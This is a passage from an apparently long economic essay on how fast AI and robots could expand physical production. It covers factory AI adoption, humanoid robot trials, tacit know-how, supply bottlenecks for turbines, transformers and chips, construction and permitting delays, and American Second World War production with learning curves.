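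*How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, places manufacturing in the lower half of sectors nationally for AI use. The software company Digit analysed the same survey and found that AI use in manufacturing had quadrupled in nearly four years, but that 87 per cent of facilities still used none, according to Automation.com's *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026). The remaining 13 per cent is lower than the figure from a 2021 survey. That survey asked plant managers about a long list of uses and technologies, which catches AI that a single general question would miss, so the lower figure doesn't mean that factories gave up AI.

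Part of the recent rise may also come from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services", and the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* reports that about 10 per cent of all businesses did in late 2025. The new question covers "any business function", according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so a foundry now counts as a user even if only its accountant uses a chatbot to draft letters. The new figures probably overstate AI use in physical production.

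Counting firms equally, by contrast, understates how much production takes place at firms that use AI, because big firms use AI more and also produce more. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers.

### What ordinary robots did

Carmakers began using industrial robots in the 1960s, so economists have had longer to measure their effect than that of AI. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 5 per cent in total over the 14 years. That is a good result for a single technology, but far below the growth that optimists expect from AI.

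Most of these robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, and they do it very well. *China's Automakers Scale Back Humanoid Robot Ambitions as Reality Bites* (An, Zhai and Ding, 2026) reports that machines already do almost all the stamping, welding and painting in car plants. In it, a manager at the carmaker Geely says that a robot able to lift 270 kilograms costs a fraction of the price of a humanoid and runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, which is at least nine years of continuous work.

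Final assembly still depends on people. Workers thread soft wiring through a car body and adjust parts that don't quite fit. The job changes with every new car model, so a conventional robot line has to be rebuilt each time. An executive at the robot maker Galaxy General told Gasgoo, in *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), that a factory often hasn't earned back the cost of one rebuild before the next model arrives. Robots run by modern AI are supposed to avoid this rebuilding by learning new tasks from examples.

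### AI robots in late 2026

In August 2026 a humanoid robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, then crashed into a padded barrier because it couldn't stop. Candelon and Asséo (2026) explain in *The jagged frontier gets a body* that the software controlling balance has improved much faster than the software that turns what a robot sees into a grasp. Factory work mostly requires grasping, which a sprint doesn't test.

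BMW has been testing robots made by Figure at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots take parts from containers, put them on a trolley and pull the trolley away. BMW's head of logistics said in August that "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Even so, BMW was expanding its tests at Spartanburg and Leipzig, eWeek reported in *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026).

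Some Chinese companies say their robots have moved beyond trials. Gasgoo reports that Galaxy General's robots have moved and picked materials at the battery maker CATL since passing acceptance tests in March, and that another robot has handled battery cells on a Buick production line since the same month, at about two seconds per cell. Several months on a working line is much better evidence than a video, though these are the companies' own accounts.

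The electronics and car company Xiaomi says its humanoids fit nuts correctly 98 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for people, and succeed 90 per cent of the time when sorting covers and folding bins. The robots therefore fail at nut-fitting twice as often as workers do. Failures also add up over a sequence of tasks. If a job has ten steps and nobody corrects mistakes, a robot that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes 82 per cent of jobs properly, while one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes 35 per cent.

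Few humanoid robots have reached factories. Gasgoo's *Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026) reports that makers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, but only 12.8 per cent, or about 2,800, went to manufacturing. By comparison, China alone installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025. A third of the humanoids went into entertainment. TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) reports that XPeng, a carmaker, plans to start producing its own humanoids in January and intends to deploy them in showrooms.

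The robot maker Unitree began working with car factories in 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, says its robots there still do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people, and need retraining for each new task. The retraining is a particular problem because the main reason for wanting the robots was that they would adapt quickly. By November, An and colleagues found Chinese carmakers scaling back their plans and moving humanoids to simpler jobs alongside people.

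### What a factory needs from a robot

Han Chen, who runs ABB Robotics in China, told Jin Yezi that industrial AI has to be safe, reliable and fast (*智能制造下半场，物理AI离接管工厂还有多远？*, 2026). Han thinks a robot slower than a worker has no value in production, only in research and data collection. ABB sells conventional robots, so Han has a commercial interest in this view, but the reasoning is sound for an assembly line. If every station has 60 seconds to finish its task and one robot takes 75, the whole line produces a fifth fewer cars.

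Han's rule is too strict for work away from the assembly line. A robot that sorts parts at 60 per cent of a person's speed but works 20 hours a day does as much as a person would in 12 hours. It could well be worth having if it were cheap and rarely broke down. This helps explain why BMW, Mercedes and Hyundai have all chosen sorting and moving parts as early jobs for humanoids.

Buyers also worry that the AI will go out of date. Han warned that if a manufacturer ties its production to one version of a model, the model may become obsolete before the manufacturer has recovered its investment. Rapid AI progress can therefore slow purchases, since a factory may do better by waiting a year. ABB has responded by putting AI inside its existing programming software, so that customers can change the model without replacing the whole system.

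Humanoid robots also have to beat simpler machines. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, called humanoids a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

Candelon and Asséo expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years, though Asséo helps sell one manufacturer's robots in Europe. Wang thinks a breakthrough in general robot intelligence is at least two or three years away and might take ten. The slowness of today's robots explains why highly capable AI models have so far had little effect on factory output, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s, when the AI running the robots will be much better.

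### Know-how that nobody has written down

Fast, reliable robots would still need to know what to do. Much of what makes a factory good is tacit knowledge, which workers use but have never written down. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion (2026), gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. These mirrors are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall.

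Smith argues that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how Zeiss does it. Each employee has different small tricks and may be unaware of some of them. No blueprint contains these tricks, so a rival couldn't get them by stealing one, and hiring a few former employees would bring over only a small part of the knowledge. Smith thinks China's hold on rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate from one another, has a similar basis. Chinese refiners have spent four decades finding cheaper ways to do the chemistry.

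AI might shorten this process. In Smith's proposal, workers wear glasses and gloves that record what they do, and sensors measure conditions throughout the plant. AI looks for patterns in the data and suggests small changes. The plant tries them, keeps the ones that work and repeats the cycle. The AI must quickly handle far more data than an engineer could, but it doesn't need to be cleverer. Smith expects weaker firms to catch up with the best and imagines leading firms improving their processes five times faster.

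Catching up would produce a one-time gain, because it ends when the gap closes. Finding further improvements would raise the growth rate for as long as there were any left to find.

Recording works best when a company's own workers already have the skill. Zeiss could film its own experts, but an American refinery can't film Chinese ones. Its workers don't know the missing techniques, so AI would have to discover them by experiment. Recordings also show everything a skilled worker does but not which parts matter, so someone has to vary the process and see what happens.

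The speed of the experiments then matters more than the speed of the AI. Suppose a refinery takes four weeks to analyse a trial and plan the next one, and one week to run it. AI that makes the analysis and planning instant cuts the cycle from five weeks to one, which is Smith's fivefold improvement. If running the trial takes four of the five weeks, the same AI allows only 25 per cent more trials a year. The refinery can run several trials at once only if it has spare equipment.

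The evidence from American factories is mixed. AI seems to have disrupted the system for sharing know-how in the older plants that McElheran and colleagues studied. Earlier researchers had observed such a system in an American car plant, where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to make changes that helped everyone doing the same job. A factory that replaces such workers before capturing what they know could lose that knowledge permanently.

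By contrast, plants that didn't use AI had about 40 per cent higher labour productivity if other plants in the same company did. This fits the idea that AI helps know-how spread between sites. But the estimate comes from the same method as the 44 per cent loss and deserves the same caution.

### Does greater intelligence run into limits?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, suspects that being smarter brings diminishing returns. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he describes intelligence as a rate of converting information into skill, and argues that this rate has a maximum. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder", which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that machines think faster and remember more, but says that people already get much of this advantage from computers and other tools.

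The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more narrowly that many events have an "irreducible error", a part nobody could predict from the available information. They think trained people are already close to that limit in many fields. They predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections. They agree that there are exceptions, such as chess, where human limitations leave a lot of room for improvement.

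Better reasoning about the data a factory already collects can't prevent every failure. Suppose 5 per cent of a refinery's batches fail, 2 per cent because operators choose the wrong settings and 3 per cent because of impurities that no instrument in the plant detects. Perfect reasoning about the existing data could reduce failures only to 3 per cent. The refinery could then reduce them further by buying a sensor that detects the impurities.

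AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence of how much it can improve factories. A mathematician can check a proof without waiting for a physical process, and no unmeasured impurity can spoil it. Noahpinion quotes the writer Clifford Sosin as saying that smarter reasoning fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts".

Smith's view is closer to these sceptics' views than it first appears. Smith thinks Chollet may be right about individual intelligence but still expects large gains from more data and more copies of AI systems. A ceiling on intelligence would limit how quickly better methods raise TFP, but people could still add millions of AI workers.

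They disagree more sharply about what data can reveal. Smith suspects that many physical processes follow regular patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, as language seems to, and that AI could exploit them. If so, people are far from the limit in those fields, and even large teams with ordinary computers would not reach it.

### Evidence that would settle it

A company with many similar plants could test this by giving a random half of them a much stronger AI model without changing their sensors. If defects and costs fell no faster in those plants than in the others, the data was the limit. The company could then keep the model the same and add sensors to a random half. Large gains from the sensors alone would support Smith's claim that AI's value comes from handling data, and would mean that progress depended on how quickly people could install instruments and run trials.

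The trial would need to last for years to show whether AI had raised the rate of improvement or only produced a one-time gain. A short trial would also make AI look worse than it is, because it would measure older plants during the early productivity drop of the J-curve.

American rare-earth refiners want to do in a few years what took their Chinese competitors four decades. Their attempt is likely to test how much AI helps people acquire tacit knowledge. Engineers could compare how much metal each refinery recovers from a tonne of ore and how much acid it uses. Prices would be a misleading measure because wages, subsidies and environmental rules differ. If new American plants full of sensors matched the best Chinese ones within about five years, AI would have made this knowledge much easier to acquire. If they were still well behind after ten years, despite good equipment and far better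 AI models than today's, the remaining knowledge would probably be the kind that people can learn only through long practice.

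## Building data centres, chip plants and factories

The rare-earth refineries will take years to produce results, but the AI industry's building boom already shows how quickly some kinds of physical production respond to money. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft told investors that they planned to spend around $650 billion that year, mostly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. If a product stays scarce when buyers have this much to spend, either it is hard to make quickly or its makers have some reason not to expand. Better engineering can speed up a slow process, but it does little to get a company to expand if the company fears the boom will end.

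### Gas turbines

Data-centre developers want gas turbines, which burn natural gas to drive a generator, because a turbine on site can supply power before the grid does. Reuters' *Analysis-AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines* (2026) describes developers searching the world for second-hand machines because the wait for new ones stretches into the next decade. Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026), drawing on the same reporting, gives an average wait of about six years for a turbine ordered now in the United States. Worldwide orders exceed 100 gigawatts (GW), each about the output of a large nuclear reactor, while manufacturers can build only 60 to 70 GW a year.

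Buyers spend most of the six-year wait for a gas turbine in a queue. GE Vernova (2025) reported that its orders and reservations grew from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025. By July 2026 they had reached 116 GW, and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a queue of nearly 70 GW and waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Mitsubishi had another 35 GW of large turbines on order. The three companies' backlogs together equal more than three years of output from all the world's turbine factories.

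The makers could shorten the queue by expanding faster, but the last slump made them wary. When demand for large turbines fell in 2017, GE's power division announced 12,000 job cuts and Siemens announced 6,900, many of them also in its power business. Suppose a new turbine factory costs $1 billion and earns $200 million a year at full capacity. It would earn $1.4 billion if the boom lasts seven years, but only $400 million if it lasts two. An owner who sees a 40 per cent chance of the short boom expects to earn $1 billion, which just covers the cost. That owner might reasonably wait despite a long queue, since customers can cancel their orders.

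That caution is now fading. Mitsubishi plans to double its manufacturing capacity (Penrod 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). GE Vernova had already added hundreds of factory workers and machines by late 2025, Utility Dive reported. The Italian maker Ansaldo has returned to the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could last until 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). They have an interest in predicting high demand because they sell turbines, but if they believe the forecast, they also have good reason to expand production.

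Caution is only part of the explanation, because specialised parts and skilled people are also scarce. The blades in the hottest part of a large turbine are often single crystals of nickel alloy, and the few foundries that can cast them also supply jet-engine makers. The law firm Foley notes that gas projects for data centres now compete with oil and gas companies for the same engineers and manufacturing slots. One proposed 9.2 GW project in southern Ohio could need 24 to 30 large turbines, about a seventh of a year's world output.

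Buyers have found substitutes for new turbines from the three big makers. Used turbines in good condition sell for $1.5 million to $1.7 million per megawatt, compared with $2 million to $2.5 million for new ones. *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI installed eight refurbished jet engines. The data-centre builder Crusoe ordered 13 turbines based on jet engines, totalling 650 megawatts, and the ship-engine maker Wärtsilä has booked about 3 gigawatts of American data-centre orders. SemiAnalysis lists other new suppliers, including Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that has sold Crusoe 1.2 gigawatts of turbines. These orders are still small compared with the queue at the three big makers.

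Turbines also show where the cost-share rule fails. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at $50 billion or more. A gigawatt of new turbines costs at most $2.5 billion, about 5 per cent of that. Under the rule, turbines would count as a minor expense, but the rest of the investment earns nothing without power.

### Transformers and grid connections

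Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and every power station and data centre needs them. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a large transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. Makers are expanding, but not quickly. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50 per cent by 2030, or about 10 per cent a year. Prolec, a transformer maker that GE Vernova agreed to buy, has put about $300 million into plants in the United States and Mexico. Its spending is due to peak in 2026 to support revenue in 2028, according to the earnings call in StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

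Skilled labour matters more for large transformers than for most factory goods. Engineers design many of them individually, and workers wind much of the copper by hand, a job that takes years to learn well. Capable robots might help a great deal with the winding, but today's factory robots do best at tasks that don't vary between units. The cores also need a special steel that few mills produce.

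Grid connections often take even longer. A new data centre can be running within a year, while the energy infrastructure to supply it could take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. In 2024 Dominion, the utility serving northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, warned that the largest new ones might wait up to seven years for a connection. Power stations also face long waits. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American plants completed in 2023 typically took about five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, compared with under two years for plants built in the early 2000s.

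Most of this delay comes from getting permission to build. The developers of SunZia, a power line across New Mexico and Arizona, spent about 17 years on planning and permits before construction began in 2023, and expected to finish building within about three years. Robots that doubled the speed of construction would have shortened the 20-year project by about a year and a half.

But grid operators need the studies they carry out before connecting a large data centre, because they have to work out what happens if it suddenly stops drawing power. 404 Media reports that lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when a single data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that serves 67 million people.

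Different rules could free a lot of grid capacity without new construction. Grids have to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 per cent of their yearly consumption when the grid was under most strain. This would be a large one-off gain, but growing demand would use it up within a few years. The estimate also leaves out local bottlenecks, such as a full power line between the data centre and the nearest substation.

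### Memory chips

AI processors need fast memory to hold the data they are working on. This high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data, so AI orders leave much less for phones and computers. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity.

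Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's memory, and they were in serious financial trouble shortly before the shortage. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won (roughly $11 billion) in 2023, after a glut drove down prices. Memory makers cut investment, and new plants take years to build. Micron expects its new Idaho plant to process its first wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, in 2027, nearly four years after construction began.

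Memory makers already knew how to build the plants, so the shortage came mainly from their caution about expanding, and then from construction time. Long-term supply agreements are a sensible remedy because a buyer that commits to several years of purchases takes on some of the risk of a slump, which lets the maker afford to build. If AGI made future demand obvious, companies might expand much earlier than they do now, so today's waits may overstate how slowly industry would respond.

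### Why leading-edge chips are the hardest case

Making the most advanced processors involves several of these problems and some others. A leading-edge chip plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion, takes two to four years to build and contains hundreds or thousands of specialised machines. The most important machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the circuit pattern on the wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and it produces several dozen a year at hundreds of millions of dollars each.

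A customer waits 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine. Assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation at the chip plant. To raise output, ASML would need more staff and another assembly hall, and its suppliers would have to expand too. They include Zeiss, whose mirrors depend on know-how that nobody has written down.

After a chip plant is finished, engineers still have to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. Reaching a good yield on a new process has typically taken one to two years. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Simulations don't capture all these interactions, and some defects appear only when the plant runs at full volume. Engineers therefore have to process real wafers, which takes months each time.

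As in a refinery, AI could speed up the analysis of a trial in a chip plant but not the trial itself. If a wafer takes three months to process and one to analyse, instant analysis would allow four rounds of trials a year instead of three. AI might also choose much better experiments, which could matter more than the extra round. A plant that raised the share of its chips that work from 70 to 90 per cent would produce 29 per cent more working chips with the same machines.

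Caution affects even investment in chip plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that January that he was nervous about investing so much, because misjudging AI demand would be a disaster for the company.

### How much AGI could speed up chip production

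An engineer who builds AI tools for an American chip plant estimates that if AI could suddenly do all digital office work at ten times human speed, chip output would grow only 20 to 30 per cent faster over the next two to three years than it otherwise would. Output of leading-edge chips would grow by 16.8 to 18.2 per cent a year, compared with the 14 per cent that the industry association SEMI projects. Growth in total chip output would rise from 7 per cent to between 8.4 and 9.1 per cent.

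The estimate refers to the growth rate, and the difference in output is smaller. If output grew by 18.2 per cent a year instead of 14, the world would produce about 11 per cent more leading-edge chips after three years.

The engineer expects AI to improve factory design and speed up defect analysis and technician training. It would not make ASML's suppliers expand immediately, shorten the months a wafer spends in the plant or reveal a fault that takes weeks of running to appear. Humanoid robots would add little, because leading-edge plants already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair, where a robot that fits the wrong seal could ruin a lot of expensive work. Technicians are scarce, but people can train for entry-level jobs in 8 to 10 weeks and for a full qualification in about two years.

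This is a reasonable account of the first few years, though the numbers are an informed guess, not a model result. They depend heavily on the short period, because plants and machines already on order largely determine what the industry can produce two or three years from now. Almost any change would look small over that time. The estimate is a much weaker guide to year eight, when companies could have built plants that AI designed, with equipment from suppliers that had also expanded. The engineer suggests a good test: if ASML went from about 65 EUV machines a year to over 200 within two years, the limits would look more organisational than physical.

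### Could chips hold back a robot economy?

If machines did all the work, every robot would need computer chips. Some researchers therefore worry that chip production would limit how fast the whole economy could double, either from the start or after the first few doublings.

Binder, who calculated that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, replies that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs. Binder prices a server with eight AI processors, including its share of the data centre, at about $425,000 and assumes that it can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. Computing would then cost a few thousand dollars per worker, compared with $30,000 for a robot's body. The economy could therefore spend far more on chip plants without giving up much else, and could make up for long construction times by building more plants at once.

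Production of older types of chip could also expand more easily than production of the newest ones, since they don't need EUV machines. Older chips would be good enough for many of the motor controllers and sensors in a robot. But running the AI itself on them would take more silicon and more electricity, which would lengthen the queue for turbines.

This reply is weakest where it infers that an input with a small share of cost can cause only a small problem. In 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that a chip shortage would reduce car production by 7.7 million that year, even though chips were a small part of each car's cost. Many of the missing chips were older types, whose production chipmakers had found too unprofitable to expand. But the shortage eased within about two years, so it supports Binder's view over longer periods.

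The share is also uncertain. Binder's figure for the computing power of a human brain rests on an estimate with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If an AI worker needs a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, the computing costs over $300,000 per worker, ten times the cost of the robot's body. Better software would reduce the computing each worker needs. If that amount halved every year and the stock of leading-edge chips grew by 18 per cent a year, the number of AI workers could still rise 2.4-fold a year.

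The worry is most convincing when it concerns timing. If a chip plant takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, companies must always be building plants for an economy eight times today's size. They might do that once everyone expected the boom to continue, but few would take the risk at the beginning. Binder's argument about chips mainly concerns an economy already arranged for growth. Binder also doubts that chips would hold back the transition from today's economy, but has not investigated that in detail. If that view is wrong, chips could delay the start of rapid growth by several years without lowering the eventual growth rate.

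### The decline of construction productivity

Chip plants, power stations and data centres all need builders, and American builders have become less productive. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that output per construction worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970, while output per worker in the whole economy roughly doubled. They calculate that if construction productivity had grown by 1 per cent a year instead, output per worker in the whole economy would now be about 10 per cent higher.

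Flawed price statistics do not seem to explain the decline in construction productivity. Official price indexes may miss some of the improvement in houses since 1970, which would understate how much builders produce, but the decline remained when Goolsbee and Syverson tried other price measures. They also counted houses built per worker, which needs no price index, and found that this had stagnated or fallen too.

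They also found that builders now get less output from the same quantity of materials, and that work has not moved to the states where builders are most productive. In steel, by contrast, much of the productivity growth came from production moving to minimills and weak plants closing.

Goolsbee and Syverson don't settle what went wrong. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2024), Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues argue that land-use rules keep projects small, which keeps building firms small, and that small firms invest little in better methods. If so, a construction robot would face the same obstacle as earlier machines, because a builder who puts up five houses a year on scattered plots has little reason to buy equipment that takes five hundred houses to pay for itself.

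### How long a factory takes to build

Well-run projects are much faster than these averages. Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 days to construct. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts the time from groundbreaking to trial production at about eight months. The table lists the paper's other estimates for similar factories.

| Project | Time before production |
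|---|---|
| New factory in China, at best | 6–9 months |
| New factory in China, usually | 10–12 months |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Refit of an American car plant | 6–10 months |

Tesla's record suggests that much of the gap in building speed between China and the West comes from permitting. Its car factory near Berlin took about two years from the first site clearance to production in March 2022. Tesla built it under provisional permits and received final approval only that month, well after the planned opening date. In Shanghai, officials had helped Tesla get land, permits and loans, and crews worked around the clock.

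Chip plants take longer everywhere. TSMC began building in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. It blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. Its plant at Kumamoto, in southern Japan, took about two years and eight months, but makes older types of chip.

Refitting is quick because the building, the power connection, the permits and many of the workers are already there. Ford's 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant takes 8 to 10 months to convert from petrol to electric vehicles. In 2024 xAI turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into one of the world's largest data centres in 122 days. Refits are therefore the fastest way for a Western country to start an industrial boom. But a country has a limited number of old factories to convert, and converting a working plant means it stops making its old product.

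The figures cover only the time until production starts, and factories usually take longer to reach full output. They also hold only if suppliers can provide enough parts, which may be harder for robots than for cars. Denain and Rivière reasonably conclude that after a sudden jump in demand, output can't rise far above its existing trend until the first new factories open. Companies can build many factories at once, so this delay doesn't cap later growth, but long construction times do slow it somewhat by tying up capital that isn't yet producing anything.

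### Permits and politics

If law causes much of the delay, more capable AI may not remove it. The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, reviews the large sectors of the American economy and finds that a lack of technology rarely holds them back. Land-use policy drives the cost of housing in big cities. Anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a pipeline, a power line or a mine faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, America had banned supersonic flight over land for 50 years, and the government had opposed cutting freight train crews by even one person.

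Dourado cites the past few decades, when computers and the internet changed daily life but productivity grew slowly. AI will certainly transform the media, where no permit is needed to enter the industry, but Dourado estimates that media makes up perhaps 2 per cent of world output. Without political reform of the bigger sectors, stagnation would continue "no matter how good AI models get".

The essay dates from 2023, and some of its examples have already changed. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. The order shows that such rules can end, though this one had lasted half a century.

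A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI* argues that excessive regulation is a problem when an economy grows by 2 or 3 per cent a year but probably wouldn't matter much at 20 or 30, because blocking projects would mean giving up more. A town that turns away a factory does give up more when factories are more profitable. But the commenter assumes that fast growth has already started, and permit requirements could still prevent an economy from getting that far.

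A few unregulated industries might be enough to start faster growth. On LessWrong, a commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* calculated that chipmaking alone could become the main driver of that growth by about 2040 if the industry grew by 30 per cent a year, or by about 2030 if it doubled every year. Both rates are well above the 18 per cent that the chip-plant engineer thinks AGI could achieve in its first few years.

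Competition between jurisdictions is a stronger reply. A company that can't get permission in one place can build in another, and the first place then loses the jobs and taxes. Texas attracts power projects partly because its grid operator connects new plants quickly and deals with congested lines afterwards. When xAI needed more power for its Memphis data centres, it put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Countries also have military motives to compete. A government that watched a rival double its industrial output every few years would find it hard to defend a ten-year wait for a power line.

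It isn't clear how much of America's sluggishness comes from regulation. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites work by Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, who found that federal regulation alone cannot explain why American business has become less dynamic. Other possible causes include ageing populations and the slow spread of good methods between firms. The finding about federal regulation is compatible with Dourado's argument, since towns and states write most land-use rules. The same article cites evidence that market leaders are more likely to have political connections and less likely to innovate, so some companies would probably lobby to keep rules that shut out new rivals.

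Competition between states or countries also can't help with every kind of construction. A robot factory or data centre can go to whichever one wants it most, but houses have to be near people's jobs, and a power line has to cross every county between the power station and its customers, including counties that object.

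## American war production, 1940 to 1945

A government at war can override many of these objections, as the United States did during the Second World War. People who expect AI to transform industry quickly often cite that period as a precedent. The table gives rounded yearly output. The figures for merchant ships are the total weight the new ships could carry.

| Year | Military aircraft | Tanks | Merchant ships (million tons) |
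|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | 330 | 0.6 |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 4,100 | 1.1 |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 25,000 | 8.1 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 29,500 | 19.2 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 17,600 | 16.3 |

In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 planes. According to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023), the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. Factories built nearly twice that many in 1944 alone.

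Government purchases, mostly for the war, rose from 9 per cent of GDP when the war began to 44 per cent in 1945, then fell to 16 per cent by 1948. Some of the extra weapons came from economic growth, which was about 15 per cent a year from 1940 to 1944. The rest came from moving workers and materials out of civilian production, which a country can do only once.

### Yearly multipliers

A yearly multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. With a multiplier of 2.8, an industry that makes 1,000 fighter planes this year makes 2,800 next year and 7,840 the year after. The growth rate g is the natural logarithm of the multiplier. In this example g is 1.03, so output doubles about every eight months. Denain and Rivière compared the multipliers for three American products before and after the war created a sudden demand for them.

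| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 5.6 months |
| Synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5.4 months |

In the cases they consider most comparable to robots, which exclude rubber, the multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This measure understates the change. The multiplier for fighters slightly more than doubled, but their growth rate rose almost fivefold, from 0.22 to 1.03.

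The fastest growth was brief and started from very little. The tank multiplier of 4.47 matches average annual growth from 1940 to 1943. Tank output rose twelvefold in 1941, sixfold in 1942 and by less than a fifth in 1943. In 1944 it fell by 40 per cent because the army wanted fewer tanks.

The American synthetic rubber industry also started from almost nothing. Japan captured most of the world's rubber plantations in early 1942, so the United States urgently needed a synthetic replacement. Denain and Rivière note that building the industry took four years, even with enormous government funding.

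### How car makers switched to weapons

American car makers had strong sales in 1941 and were reluctant to stop making cars. The government ended civilian car production in February 1942. Some companies then refitted their plants, while others ran new factories that the government had paid for.

General Motors converted a car plant at Linden, New Jersey. The first Wildcat fighter flew from there about seven months after car production stopped, but workers had assembled it from parts supplied by Grumman, the plane's designer. Large-scale production began only in 1943. Chrysler instead built a new tank plant near Detroit. It broke ground in September 1940 and finished its first tank the following April.

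The most famous example is Willow Run, Ford's bomber factory in Michigan. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, says that it was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked Ford to build it. Ford built the plant on farmland, although it is often described as a converted car factory. Construction began in spring 1941, and the first complete bomber came out in autumn 1942. Critics had nicknamed the plant "Will It Run?" before it finally reached a bomber an hour in 1944.

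Several of the delays were avoidable. Ford made hard steel dies to stamp out aluminium parts, as it did for cars, and then had to alter them whenever the air force changed the design. Workers had long commutes, and many quit. The government opened its first dormitories for them in early 1943, months after Ford completed the first bomber.

### The learning curve

Factories also needed less labour for each weapon as they gained experience. A learning curve describes this with the formula

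hours for the nth unit = hours for the first unit × n^(−b)

where b measures how fast people learn. Each doubling of cumulative production, the total number built so far, cuts the hours by the same percentage.

Economists' favourite example is the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn* (Thompson 1999) reports that 16 American yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years. By December 1944 the yards had built an average of about 150 each, and the labour needed per ship had fallen to 45 per cent of its level three years earlier. Putting n = 150 into the formula gives b = 0.16, so each doubling of the number of ships a yard had built cut the labour per ship by about 10 per cent. If a yard's first ship took a million hours, its second would take about 900,000, its fourth 800,000 and its 150th 450,000. This is a rough average, since some yards started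 later and built fewer ships.

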